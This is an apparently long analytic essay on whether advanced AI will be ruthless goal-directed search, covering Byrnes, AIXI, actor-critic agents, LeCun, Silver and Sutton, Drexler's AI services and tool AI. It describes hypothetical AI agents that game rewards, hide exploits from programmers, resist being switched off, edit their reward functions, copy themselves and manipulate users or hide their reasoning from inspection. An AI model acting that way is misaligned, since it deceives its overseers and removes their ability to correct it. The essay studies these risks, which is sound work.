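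The sealed models could record their discoveries in notes, but Byrnes thinks they handle a large body of unfamiliar, interconnected ideas poorly when those ideas appear only in notes. He compares them to a relay of adults who have never seen linear algebra, each of whom works for an hour and leaves notes for the next. However good the notes are, nobody has time to learn the new concepts well enough to add to them.

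Alternatively, the system could update the models' parameters with each discovery, but it would then need a way to decide which discoveries to keep. If it kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects errors to pile up until the whole system went wrong. If it kept what worked, it would be selecting for results, and over the centuries this selection would replace what the models had learned from people.

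Byrnes therefore sees two possibilities. Either language models will keep relying mainly on imitation and superintelligence will come from a new paradigm, or someone will change language models to use the full power of consequentialist search. He expects the new paradigm, but says the difference hardly matters for his conclusion because both possibilities end in ruthless search. It does matter for forecasting which architecture will lead to advanced AI. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a news report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, lists new paradigms as one of four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger models, large groups of cooperating agents and AI that improves itself. Researchers disagree about whether a new approach is needed to fix current models' weaknesses in continual learning, modelling the world and forming new concepts.

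Several readers asked Byrnes why there should be only two explanations. He granted that conventional programming can also produce impressive feats, but doubted that it leads to superintelligence. If there were another promising approach, he said, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. His argument is reasonable evidence about known methods, but it doesn't exclude a mixture, in which a system searches among ideas it first learned from people.

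The sealed box is also a much harder test than advanced AI has to pass. Skilled researchers have textbooks, colleagues and laboratories, and most never start a new field. An AI could do their work and still fail the sealed-box test. So the argument is better evidence about which systems will eventually be the most capable than about which will first match skilled people. Which systems do that first depends on how capable imitation can make a system in practice.

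### AIXI as the idealised limit

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a model of consequentialist search with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, keeps those that fit its history, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

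Let h be the history so far. Its weight M(h) is a sum over all programs q that would have produced this history, given the actions AIXI took:

M(h) = Σ 2^(−length of q in bits)

The probability of observation o and reward r after action a is the share of that weight that remains once the new step joins the history:

P(o, r | h, a) = M(h, a, o, r) / M(h)

The value of a history is the expected total reward still to come, if AIXI always chooses the best action:

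V(h) = max over a of Σ P(o, r | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, o, r)]

The sum runs over all possible observations and rewards, and V is 0 at the end of AIXI's lifetime. AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum.

Suppose for simplicity that only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, so AIXI gives the shorter one a probability of 80%. The shorter program predicts that the left lever gives a reward of 1, and the longer one predicts that it gives nothing. Both predict that the right lever gives 0.7. With one step left, AIXI pulls the left lever because its expected reward is 0.8. If the lever gives nothing, the shorter program no longer fits the history and AIXI drops it. With more steps to come, the formula also accounts for how useful this information would be for later choices.

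Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, some of which never finish running. Its formula also places the agent outside the world it predicts, while any real machine is part of that world. Researchers use AIXI as a limiting case. It ranks all plans by expected reward, and the formula has no term for how the reward came about. A plan that gets reward by doing the intended task therefore has no advantage over one that gets the same reward by taking control of the device that delivers it.

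### A model-based actor-critic agent

The system Byrnes has in mind is a practical relative of AIXI. He calls it "brain-like" because he thinks that human brains run an algorithm of the same general type, a model-based actor-critic agent. Suppose a company builds an AI fitness coach in this way. Its programmers write a reward function, a piece of code that awards one point for every thousand steps on the user's tracker. The agent itself has several parts:

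- The **world model** is a network that predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. The coach's world model might predict that a reminder at noon will lead to a short walk.
- The **critic** is a network that estimates the value of a situation, V(s), meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on.
- The **actor** proposes actions, and becomes more likely to propose those that turned out better than expected.

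To plan, the actor proposes several sequences of actions, and the agent runs each one through the world model. For each sequence, the agent adds the predicted rewards to the critic's estimate of how good the final situation is. It starts carrying out the sequence with the highest total, and plans again when it sees what happened.

After each step, the agent compares the critic's old estimate with what it has since learned:

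error = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose the critic valued the coach's situation at 50 points. The coach suggests a walk, the tracker records 6,000 steps for a reward of 6, and the critic values the new situation at 55. With γ = 0.9, the error is 6 + 0.9 × 55 − 50 = 5.5. The critic's estimate of the earlier situation was too low, so training raises it by part of the error, for example a tenth, from 50 to 50.55. The world model learns from its wrong predictions in a similar way.

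The reward function evaluates a plan only after the agent has carried it out. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes emphasises that the agent relies on the critic to judge complex plans, which only approximates the reward function and may be badly wrong about situations unlike those in its training. The reward function corrects the critic afterwards, which would be too late if the plan was to copy the agent onto another computer or to edit the reward function.

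### From better fitness to an unwanted plan

At first the coach considers only reminders and walks. It predicts that a daily invitation to walk with a friend will lead to 9,000 steps a day, worth 9 points, and that constant alarms will lead to 7,000 because the user will start ignoring them. It therefore arranges the walks, which everyone likes.

A later version has a better world model, which predicts that strapping the tracker to a paint shaker will record 80,000 steps a day. That plan is worth 80 points, far more than the alternatives. The objective hasn't changed, but the search now includes plans that raise the step count without improving the user's fitness. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its programmers didn't want. In a well-known case, an AI playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners collected points by driving in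 circles while on fire.

The programmers can switch the coach off and change the code so that steps count only when the user's heart rate is up. That may be enough for a weak agent, but Byrnes suggests that if the agent is much more capable, its best remaining plan might be to force the user to exercise endlessly, under threat of death, and to stop anyone from switching it off. If the programmers add the user's satisfaction to the reward, the agent can score well by forcing the user to give good feedback.

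Byrnes accepts that this cycle of testing and repair works well today and will keep working for some time. He expects it to fail once an AI can plan around its programmers. An AI that predicts they will switch it off when they see the paint shaker has a reason to hide it. The company would then have false confidence in its repairs, because they had worked only on weaker versions that could not anticipate them.

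A reward that covers only the next hour would give the coach less reason to seek power, but Byrnes points out that it would also remove the ability to make good long-term plans. He thinks real general intelligence probably needs long-term goals. A developer content with less than general intelligence could accept this limit, so the threat depends partly on how much long-range planning people want from their systems.

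The critic can also cause trouble when the reward function is sound, through goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent's learned values extend to new situations in a way the programmers didn't intend. Byrnes's example is a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward function would favour the drug, but the person's learned values oppose it, and some people take medicine that blocks the drug's effects. From a programmer's point of view, a person who does this is an agent editing its own reward function. The example also shows that an agent trained on one reward need not pursue that reward, as Turner argued, so the search may ruthlessly optimise for a goal its programmers never specified.

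### LeCun's architecture and the Era of Experience

Two prominent research programmes aim to build agents of this general kind. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, described his in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. An "intrinsic cost" module gives each state a single number measuring the agent's discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts future costs. The agent seeks actions that keep long-run cost low, so the cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

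LeCun suggests that the cost module could contain many drives, including pain, hunger, curiosity, pleasure in human company and distress at human pain. Another module, the configurator, can adjust the cost for different tasks. But he wants the cost module to be hard-wired, so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour by learning different drives.

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that several of these drives work against human control. For example, an AI that dislikes hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it. He also doubts that the social drives would work. LeCun describes them only briefly, so Byrnes guesses at a design in which people watch video from the robot and score each frame on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy, praising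 the robot or in pain. A network trained to reproduce these scores then becomes part of the cost module. An AI might get the highest scores by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin so that they thanked it continually. Byrnes isn't certain that it would do exactly this, but he guesses that some failure of this kind is pretty likely. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might address such problems.

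The other programme comes from David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience rather than from human data. Rewards would come from "grounded signals", measurable facts about the world such as profits, exam results or energy use. Silver and Sutton suggest that even one such signal might produce broad intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world can take many skills.

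However, they propose that a neural network choose and combine signals to suit the user's request, instead of having every agent maximize one fixed number. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. It would then adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. Silver has said that such a system would detect if its paperclip production was distressing people and would change course, but he added that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research.

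So "one objective" fits both programmes only in a limited sense. At any moment the agent has one number to improve, but that number can combine many signals, and in Silver and Sutton's version the combination changes over time. Byrnes thinks this flexibility doesn't make the agent safe. If every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour when a capable agent maximises it, even a clever method of choosing among them will lead to dangerous behaviour. And if the choice ultimately depends on user satisfaction, the agent can manipulate the user. His objection is strongest for agents that can overpower or deceive their users. If a weaker agent annoyed its user, the user would correct it, as Silver expects.

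Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that specification gaming will become a serious problem again in a new paradigm because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. A developer could instead have a language model read the user's request and score the results, which is close to what Silver and Sutton suggest. The agent would then search for whatever the language model scores highly, including results it scores highly by mistake.

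### What their companies had reported by late 2026

All three researchers now have companies pursuing these ideas. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and his company AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. He repeated this at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, where he presented his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as the alternative. JEPA builds an internal representation of its surroundings, whereas a language model essentially learns to continue a sequence of words, as explained in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

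Tech Times described preprints from LeCun's circle in late May as proof that JEPA's training target is sound and as evidence that current models remain brittle. Even if the target is sound, it is only one component of the agent LeCun described. In September, AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building. It gave no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

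Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026 at a valuation of 5 billion dollars. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever and says the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Three of its new co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Ineffable will use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

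Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want agents to learn continuously from their own experience, because they think the world is far too complicated for any agent or simulator to capture once and for all. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that they are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton estimates that language models capture roughly a quarter of intelligence, and says his methods can completely stop networks from forgetting old skills as they learn new ones.

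These companies have the money and people for a serious attempt, which makes a new paradigm more plausible than if it were only a theory. But their investors were paying for a chance of success, and their founders were describing what they hope to build. A general agent that learned mostly from its own experience and did the work of skilled people would be much stronger evidence.

### Whether anyone can write down the objective

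AIXI receives its reward as an input, and a chess program gets its objective from the rules of chess. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that a general agent in the real world has no such source for its objective. He asks how programmers would write a utility function for an agent meant to fill the universe with paperclips.

Designers could define the agent's utility function over what it observes. The agent would then value the paperclips it can see, so it would lose utility whenever it looked away to make more, and a new camera could break the function. Designers could instead define the function over the agent's internal description of the world, but they would have to know in advance how a superintelligence will represent paperclips, and the function could fail whenever the agent reorganised its concepts. Millidge concludes that such agents will need a learned reward model, a network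 that estimates from examples how good a situation is.

A planner searches for the situations that its reward model rates most highly, but an imperfect model rates some situations too highly. Finding one of these is often easier than doing the task. Millidge expects the resulting plans to fit noise in the model, so that the agent acts incoherently instead of skillfully pursuing an alien goal. The accuracy of the reward model would then limit how effectively the agent could pursue any goal.

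He also sees advantages in a learned reward model. People could correct it by giving it more examples. It should handle new situations about as well as the agent's other networks, since it would be the same kind of network. Developers could also train it to detect situations unlike its examples, and it would then score unfamiliar plans almost equally.

Byrnes agrees that the planner will exploit learned scores, but he expects it to have a clear goal anyway. He imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people. While editing films, it discovers that certain strange textures fool its scoring network into giving an extremely high rating. It can then make films with these textures reliably, and it has a reason to stop people from switching the films off. A reader of Millidge's essay made the general point that an agent that makes the best choices under a broken utility function is still perfectly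 consistent.

Which of them is right depends on the kind of error. If the errors differ from plan to plan, the agent will pursue one plan after another that only looks good, and achieve little. If there is one stable error, such as the coach's confusion of tracker counts with fitness, the agent can exploit it efficiently. Training should tend to remove the first kind of error, because an agent that achieves little earns little reward, but it can reinforce the second.

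Another reader told Byrnes that planners exploit mistakes in their world models too. An agent that works in the real world must learn to resist this, and the same techniques might protect its values. That could help, but an agent can learn from a false prediction when its plan fails, whereas a plan that exploits a flaw in the reward function succeeds by the agent's own measure, so someone else has to notice the problem.

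### Human social instincts

People plan, learn from reward and have built a civilisation, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts this as evidence that capable search can coexist with kindness. He attributes the kindness to social instincts that evolution made part of the brain's reward function. He says nobody knows how that part works, and he has spent years trying to find out.

Byrnes gives the example of seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream. Someone without social instincts would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, and would join only if they wanted some. Most people would also feel slightly inclined to join because Ahmed is doing it, especially if they admire him. Byrnes thinks that an agent without a reward for fitting in would have only the first reaction. It could understand people's wishes perfectly but treat them only as information.

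One reader suggested that developers needn't copy the human mechanism. People who secretly exploited their friends tended to be found out, so evolution favoured those who really cared. Developers could apply similar pressure by inspecting the network's internals and having other AIs check for deception.

Byrnes replies that evolution selected among reward functions, whereas programmers usually write the reward function themselves and let the agent learn from it. He also argues that a ruthless agent, if clever enough, could copy any behaviour that earned a kind agent more reward, so training on behaviour would at best favour neither. If developers trained against bad intentions that an inspection tool detected, the AI might only learn to hide its thoughts.

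The reader's proposal depends on the checks improving as fast as the agent does. Byrnes's reply assumes that the agent can tell when honesty has no downside for it and when it could lie safely, which is more plausible for a superintelligence than for the first advanced AI. He thinks a solution probably exists, but adds that the example of humans doesn't prove it, since kindness might require growing up with a human body in a human community.

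### Language models that learn to search

Several readers objected to Byrnes's second branch, arguing that reinforcement learning could turn language models into capable searchers that keep fairly human aims, because the models start out by imitating people. One thought it more than 50% likely that the effects of character training, which teaches a model to act on stated principles, would survive reinforcement learning if developers kept repeating the character training. A model might also interpret new experiences in light of its existing values, as people do, and so strengthen those values.

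Byrnes doubts that an AI's original human-like character would last through unlimited learning. An AI that invents one new field after another needs some test of which ideas are good, and he thinks this test would act as an objective. The more the AI learned from it, the less its original character would matter.

He also thinks character training depends on what the model has learned from human text. People in that text who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest, so a model that begins with the promise tends to continue honestly. If they always lied after making the promise, the same training would produce a model that lies. As the model moves away from human text, the training can rely less on these patterns. Developers could instead use a fixed AI judge to reward good character, but under strong training the model would learn to fool the judge, and weak training might not correct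 the model's drift.

These replies are strongest for a system that keeps learning without people for a very long time. They are weaker for an AI that does a few years of supervised research, because its developers could check its character and retrain it throughout. The second branch could therefore lead to advanced AI with human-like aims even if Byrnes is right about where unlimited learning eventually leads.

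Byrnes has named results that would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning, and got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if heavy reinforcement learning made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable as any language and the model still wasn't ruthless. He might be confused if such a model achieved things that were astronomically unlikely for the original pretrained model, however cleverly researchers sampled from it. Developers have little reason to give up pretraining, so evidence is more likely to come from language models that get a growing share of their abilities from reinforcement learning.

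## The view that advanced AI can be built from tools and services

The planners that worry Byrnes work out what to do and then do it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could leave out the second step. The resulting program, which he called a "tool AI", would analyse a problem and report the options, and people would decide which to carry out, if any. Later writers extended the idea from one program to many, each with a limited job, that together could do everything people might want from a general agent.

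### Karnofsky's tool AI

*Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, sets out his definitions of the two kinds of system. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and other actions that scored well.

*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. If he doesn't like it, he can change a setting or ignore the route, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick him into taking it. He grants that someone could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as Shah did for the twitching robot, but says no such function drives it.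 Every application he knew of worked essentially this way, so he thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI.

A tool can still recommend something terrible. *Tools versus agents* imagines asking one how to prevent human suffering. The tool proposes two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases and make people immortal. Anyone who reads both will reject the first, but other bad plans may be harder to spot. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, points out that the tool's summary may omit the drawback people would care about most, or describe the plan in the most attractive terms. A tool might recommend a cancer drug and list its price and survival rate without mentioning that it causes infertility, because nobody told the programmers that this mattered. Users are also likely to check less carefully as they come to trust the tool.

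### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Karnofsky's tool answers one question at a time, and somebody has to know what to ask next. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a larger arrangement, "comprehensive AI services", in which some systems perform tasks, others coordinate them, and others build new systems when the existing ones can't do a job. Some of the services may be agents, but each has a bounded task. Drexler intends "comprehensive" to be as broad as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Anyone who claims that a general agent could do more therefore has to explain why no set of services could do the same.

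Drexler's example of a bounded task is translation, which ends when the service returns the text in another language. Translating well might require superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but planning to affect the world afterwards wouldn't help the service translate. If developers score it on both quality and the amount of computing it uses, training will tend to remove any computation that doesn't improve the translation. Drexler compares this to engineering a race car, which gets worse at carrying passengers as it gets better at racing. Heavy optimisation can therefore make a system narrower and safer, provided that its task is limited in time and scope and its score penalises resource use and side effects.

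Limiting a system's tasks in scope and time weakens the argument from instrumental convergence. A translation system with two seconds to finish a page would do worse if it spent one of them securing its power supply. Drexler adds that, under Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, even a very intelligent system can have a small, time-limited goal.

The arrangement also has to be able to improve AI itself. Drexler argues that as AI advances, it will gradually automate more human tasks, including those that make up AI research. These include developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. No single system needs to be good at all of them. A better chip speeds up the search for better networks, which then help design the next chip. Progress could accelerate greatly without any agent that rewrites itself. In 2019 Drexler expected researchers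 to keep supplying the fundamental ideas for some time, while automation made it faster to test and combine them.

He thinks someone will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, since a full set of services would include the service of building agents. But he expects that broad services will come first, or readily could, and that people could then use them to defend against dangerous agents. This forecast favours services if the "most likely route" means the one that comes first or performs most tasks. It is less informative about which kind of system will eventually be the most capable.

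### A cancer project without a general agent

Drexler tests his proposal on cancer research, which other writers had used to show why general agents are dangerous. In their example, a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources, fill the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that no developer would naturally treat cancer research as one task. The work includes modelling cells, running experiments, reviewing proposals, allocating funding and treating patients, and different systems could automate each of these.

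Drexler describes the roles in general terms. A project to find a drug for pancreatic cancer might go like this:

1. A modelling service gets a week of computing time to suggest proteins that a drug could block. It returns a ranked list with the evidence for each, and stops.
2. The institute's scientists choose a protein. Three design services compete to propose molecules that block it, and a fourth service scores points by finding flaws in their proposals.
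3. A laboratory service tests the 20 best molecules on cells. It can spend up to a fixed sum with approved suppliers.
4. Many of the molecules turn out to damage liver cells, and no existing service can predict this. A development service gathers data, trains a new predictor, tests it and delivers it.
5. A planning service describes three possible clinical trials, with their costs and their expected effects on patients. Another service, trained to predict what people approve of, marks the points that deserve the committee's attention.
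6. The committee chooses a trial, a regulator authorises it, and doctors and patients decide whether to take part.

The fourth step looks most like the work of a general agent because it gives the collection of services a new ability, but the development service's task ends once its predictor passes the tests. Curing cancer is the overall goal of the people at the institute and not the task of any service, so no service has a reason to kidnap anyone or to stop the institute from cancelling the project.

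The project's safety depends on its boundaries and on the people who check its results. A spending limit does little, for example, if the laboratory service can raise it. Drexler also warns that oversight isn't enough when people approve of something that harms them. News written to spread regardless of truth and food designed to stimulate appetite already sell well, and competing AI services could be much better at producing such products.

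### A scientist without aims

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a different way to keep goals out of AI in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but have no aims of its own. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another would use the theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer:

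P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory), summed over all theories

Suppose the cancer institute asks whether a drug will cause serious harm in a trial. One theory, with a probability of 70%, is that the body clears the drug quickly, which would make the chance of harm 10%. The other, with a probability of 30%, is that the drug builds up in the liver, which would make the chance 60%. The overall chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 25%. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 10%. In a real case there are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum.

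Bengio and his colleagues suggest that such a system could speed up research and also act as a guardrail for agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This use already assumes that people will build agents. The Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent, so even if it worked exactly as intended, it would remain without aims only if people wanted to keep it that way. A short program could query it for the action most likely to make a company profitable, carry out that action, and repeat. These are the two steps of Karnofsky's agent, with a very good predictor doing the first.

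### Why people may want agents anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will outcompete them economically.

His economic argument begins with the time that people take, which limits how much a faster AI can speed up a process. If a process takes 100 days and people account for 10 of them, speeding up the AI's 90 days of work tenfold cuts the total to 19 days. Even an infinitely fast AI can't bring it below 10. If people take a share h of the original time, the process can run at most 1/h times as fast while they remain involved. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a stock-trading system, a faster AI can at most double the system's speed, and a competitor without that person will win. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as the AI improves.

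People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer suggested moves and the person picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. The human players' remaining job was mostly to prepare openings in advance. Gwern thinks advice is usually a substitute for what customers want, as when someone who asks Google Maps for a route would rather arrive without driving.

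Drexler has a partial answer. He accepts that speed will push people to hand over "tactical" decisions, such as steering a vehicle or launching a defensive missile, but argues that strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer an excellent set of options, and a leader in a hurry can choose from a short list in seconds. People can also approve in advance a strategy that includes very fast responses. This is convincing for the cancer project, since tumours take months to respond to a drug and an afternoon's committee meeting adds little delay. It's less convincing for a business that makes thousands of small decisions a day, because those decisions may add up to a strategy that nobody chose.

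Gwern's argument from intelligence is that a system learns better if it can act, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to the nearest tenth of a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a vaccine spoils. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about 10 tests, because each test halves the range. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand. AlphaGo benefited in the same way on a larger scale. It first became about as good as a professional by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in human games.

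Gwern adds a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better when other actions help. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also leaves out the drawbacks of unused abilities, which Drexler would say take computing power to run and make a product harder to test.

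The examples also use the word "agent" broadly. Gwern counts it as an action when a network decides which part of a picture to examine more closely, or how long to work on a problem. Such choices improve a network, but they don't make it an agent in Tarsney's sense, because they don't give it a goal in the outside world. A laboratory could make "choose the next temperature" a service limited to 10 tests. So the argument from intelligence mainly shows that capable systems will make choices as they learn and compute. The economic argument is a better reason to expect them to act in the world with less and less supervision.

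### Shah's five arguments and Carlsmith's reasons

Shah denied that intelligence alone implies goals, but he also asked whether people would build goal-directed systems anyway. He considered five arguments.

People want AI to help them achieve their goals, so it seems natural to build AI that pursues those goals. Shah thinks this mainly shows that the person and the AI together should pursue a goal. If the AI is much more intelligent, the person will probably delegate most decisions to it, and the AI itself will then look goal-directed. But even a small human contribution could make a difference. For example, a person might tell the AI what to do each morning, and the AI might plan only until that evening. Shah says such an AI could be extremely powerful without any long-term goal, though he warns that very powerful planning over a single day is probably unsafe too.

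Another argument for goal-directed AI is that its search can find solutions people wouldn't think of, like AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Shah considers this a good argument, because few other known methods let AI exceed human performance. He still thinks it's worth looking for alternatives, such as a system that learns to reason as people do and then reasons for much longer, or one that remains unsure of the goal and asks when the options differ greatly.

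Reinforcement learning was also the method Shah thought most likely to produce superhuman AI. In its mathematics, an agent maximises long-run reward. He observed, however, that the agents of the time mostly repeated what had worked before, and that they trained in separate episodes. Training an AI chief executive this way would mean letting it run a company badly many times, for years at a time. He expected developers to need some other method, which might not produce a goal-directed system. One reader objected that a network might learn to pursue goals that extended beyond the end of its episode. Shah answered that an agent that saved money for after the episode would earn less reward during it, so training would select against that agent.

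Shah gives little weight to the remaining two arguments. The first is that humans, and perhaps some animals, are both intelligent and goal-directed. He regards this as close to a single example, and evolution produced both humans and animals by a blind search that developers needn't copy. The second is that a goal makes a system predictable, just as you can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without knowing his moves. Shah doesn't see the appeal of predictability if the prediction is that the system will cause a catastrophe. He adds that developers usually know much more about a system than its goal, and can use that knowledge to make better predictions.

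He concludes that people would build goal-directed AI by default, because they can easily express what they want as goals. Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory and AI safety, added some reasons in the discussion. A group of people might agree to hand a decision to an AI if they could verify that its goal combined their interests fairly. Someone might also trust an AI with a fixed, visible goal more than one that obeys a distant stranger, and might want an AI whose goal nobody could corrupt. In these cases people would want an AI with a lasting goal, because a service that keeps taking new orders can't provide these advantages.

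The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a related case about "agentic planning", which means making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. He expects strong incentives to build systems that plan in this way because so many valuable tasks require it. The available training methods may also make it cheaper to develop one general planner and direct it to different tasks than to build a separate system for each. Planning could also be an unintended by-product of training a sophisticated system for something else. The point about cost challenges Drexler most directly because, although he grants that services could become agents, he assumes that building and maintaining a great many specialised systems will be practical.

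### What language-model agents bear out

Tarsney doesn't consider a language model particularly agentic on its own, but developers have turned such models into agents. Although he says it is far from obvious that advanced AI must be agentic, he expects people to keep making systems more agentic, because a system that carries out complex plans can replace human labour. This is Gwern's economic argument, and it has held up well.

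Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculating from acting. Many coding agents can either show a proposed change and wait for approval or make the change immediately. The same network works as a tool or an agent depending on the mode, which the user can switch in a second. Tool AI is therefore feasible but not very stable, because users who tire of approving changes can easily let the system act without approval.

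Drexler's predictions have been partly right. Developers usually train a model centrally, test it and release it as a product that performs tasks for customers, much as he described. He also predicted that development would remain separate from use, as with self-driving cars that share a central training process instead of each learning alone. But he expected optimisation to produce focused systems, and wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Today one language model can translate a letter, write a program and plan a journey. Pretraining on a huge range of text gave single systems broad abilities, and giving such a system a new instruction has often been cheaper than building a new service. This outcome is closer to what Carlsmith expected.

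Shah's doubts about reinforcement learning also look reasonable. Agents got much of their ability from imitation, rather than from years of trial and error at running companies.

None of this shows that the agents have lasting goals. Suppose a company tells an agent to move its records to a new database, and the agent works through the night. It has to remember its goal, notice when a step fails and find a way around the problem, and a week-long task would require even more of this. But Shah's agent that takes orders every morning could do such work too, and so could one of Drexler's services with a large enough budget. The length of a task measures how long a system can pursue a goal that someone gave it, not whether it has any goals once the task is done.

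It would be more telling if the agent did things its task didn't require, such as copying itself to another machine or setting aside computing time for a project of its own. An agent that stops when the job is done, and works just as hard on the next one, behaves as Drexler would expect. Longer tasks weaken his argument for safety, however. A translation system with two seconds to work has no use for extra resources, but an agent with a month to complete a project could have a good reason to acquire computing power or avoid interruption during that month.

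### Whether a collection of services can have a goal

Drexler argues that a collection of services with small tasks doesn't automatically pursue something larger. There is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one, and agents that each act rationally can still produce a result that is bad for all of them. In the cancer project, the design services compete with one another and with the service that looks for flaws. A scientist can consult one of them about another, which would be impossible if they were a single agent. Drexler adds that a fixed program can't negotiate or adjust its behaviour to suit a partner, so developers can prevent services from learning to collude.

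These are good reasons to reject the assumption that a group of AIs must act as one agent, but they don't show that a group can't act as one. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some human groups, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. The departments of a company compete for money, and its board may vote in cycles like the one Alice, Bob and Carol produced. An observer can still predict much of what the company does by assuming that it wants profit. List and Pettit think the difficulty of adding up members' preferences even supports their view, because it means nobody can reduce the group's attitudes to those of its members. Carlsmith also allows that a planner could consist of many parts that don't plan.

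A collection could also acquire a goal without collusion. Suppose the cancer institute automatically gives more computing time to planning services whose proposals the committee approves. Some services happen to describe risks in duller language, and the committee approves their proposals slightly more often. They get more computing time, and developers copy their methods into new services. After a few years the collection is very good at getting approval, including for trials that the committee would have rejected if it had understood them. No service planned this or represents "get approval" as a goal. But that goal predicts what the collection does, so the collection is goal-directed to some degree by MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

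Drexler expects unintended interactions among services to be routine, and says that coupled services could develop risky, agent-like behaviour. He points out that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors, and calls for more study of the conditions that prevent something similar in AI. He hopes researchers would meet many small failures first and learn from them. In the example, learning from these failures would require someone at the institute to compare approved proposals with their results and notice that the dull descriptions had hidden real risks.

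The chance that a collection of services becomes goal-directed probably depends on how its owners connect them. Selection can change little if the services are fixed, their budgets are separate, and people approve each transfer of money. A common goal can emerge more easily when the services have shared memory, automatic budgets and one score for the whole collection.

The simplest way for a collection of services to become a goal-directed agent is for someone to give it an open-ended goal. Drexler's full arrangement includes a service that coordinates all the others and gives users a single point of contact. A user's request for a pancreatic cancer drug is finished when the drug is ready, but a company owner could tell the coordinator to keep increasing profits, a task with no end, and it could use every ability in the collection to do so. Drexler considers it possible, and perhaps likely,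 that people will build agents to maximise money, and says that these present particularly difficult problems.

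## The view that advanced AI will grow out of predictors of human text

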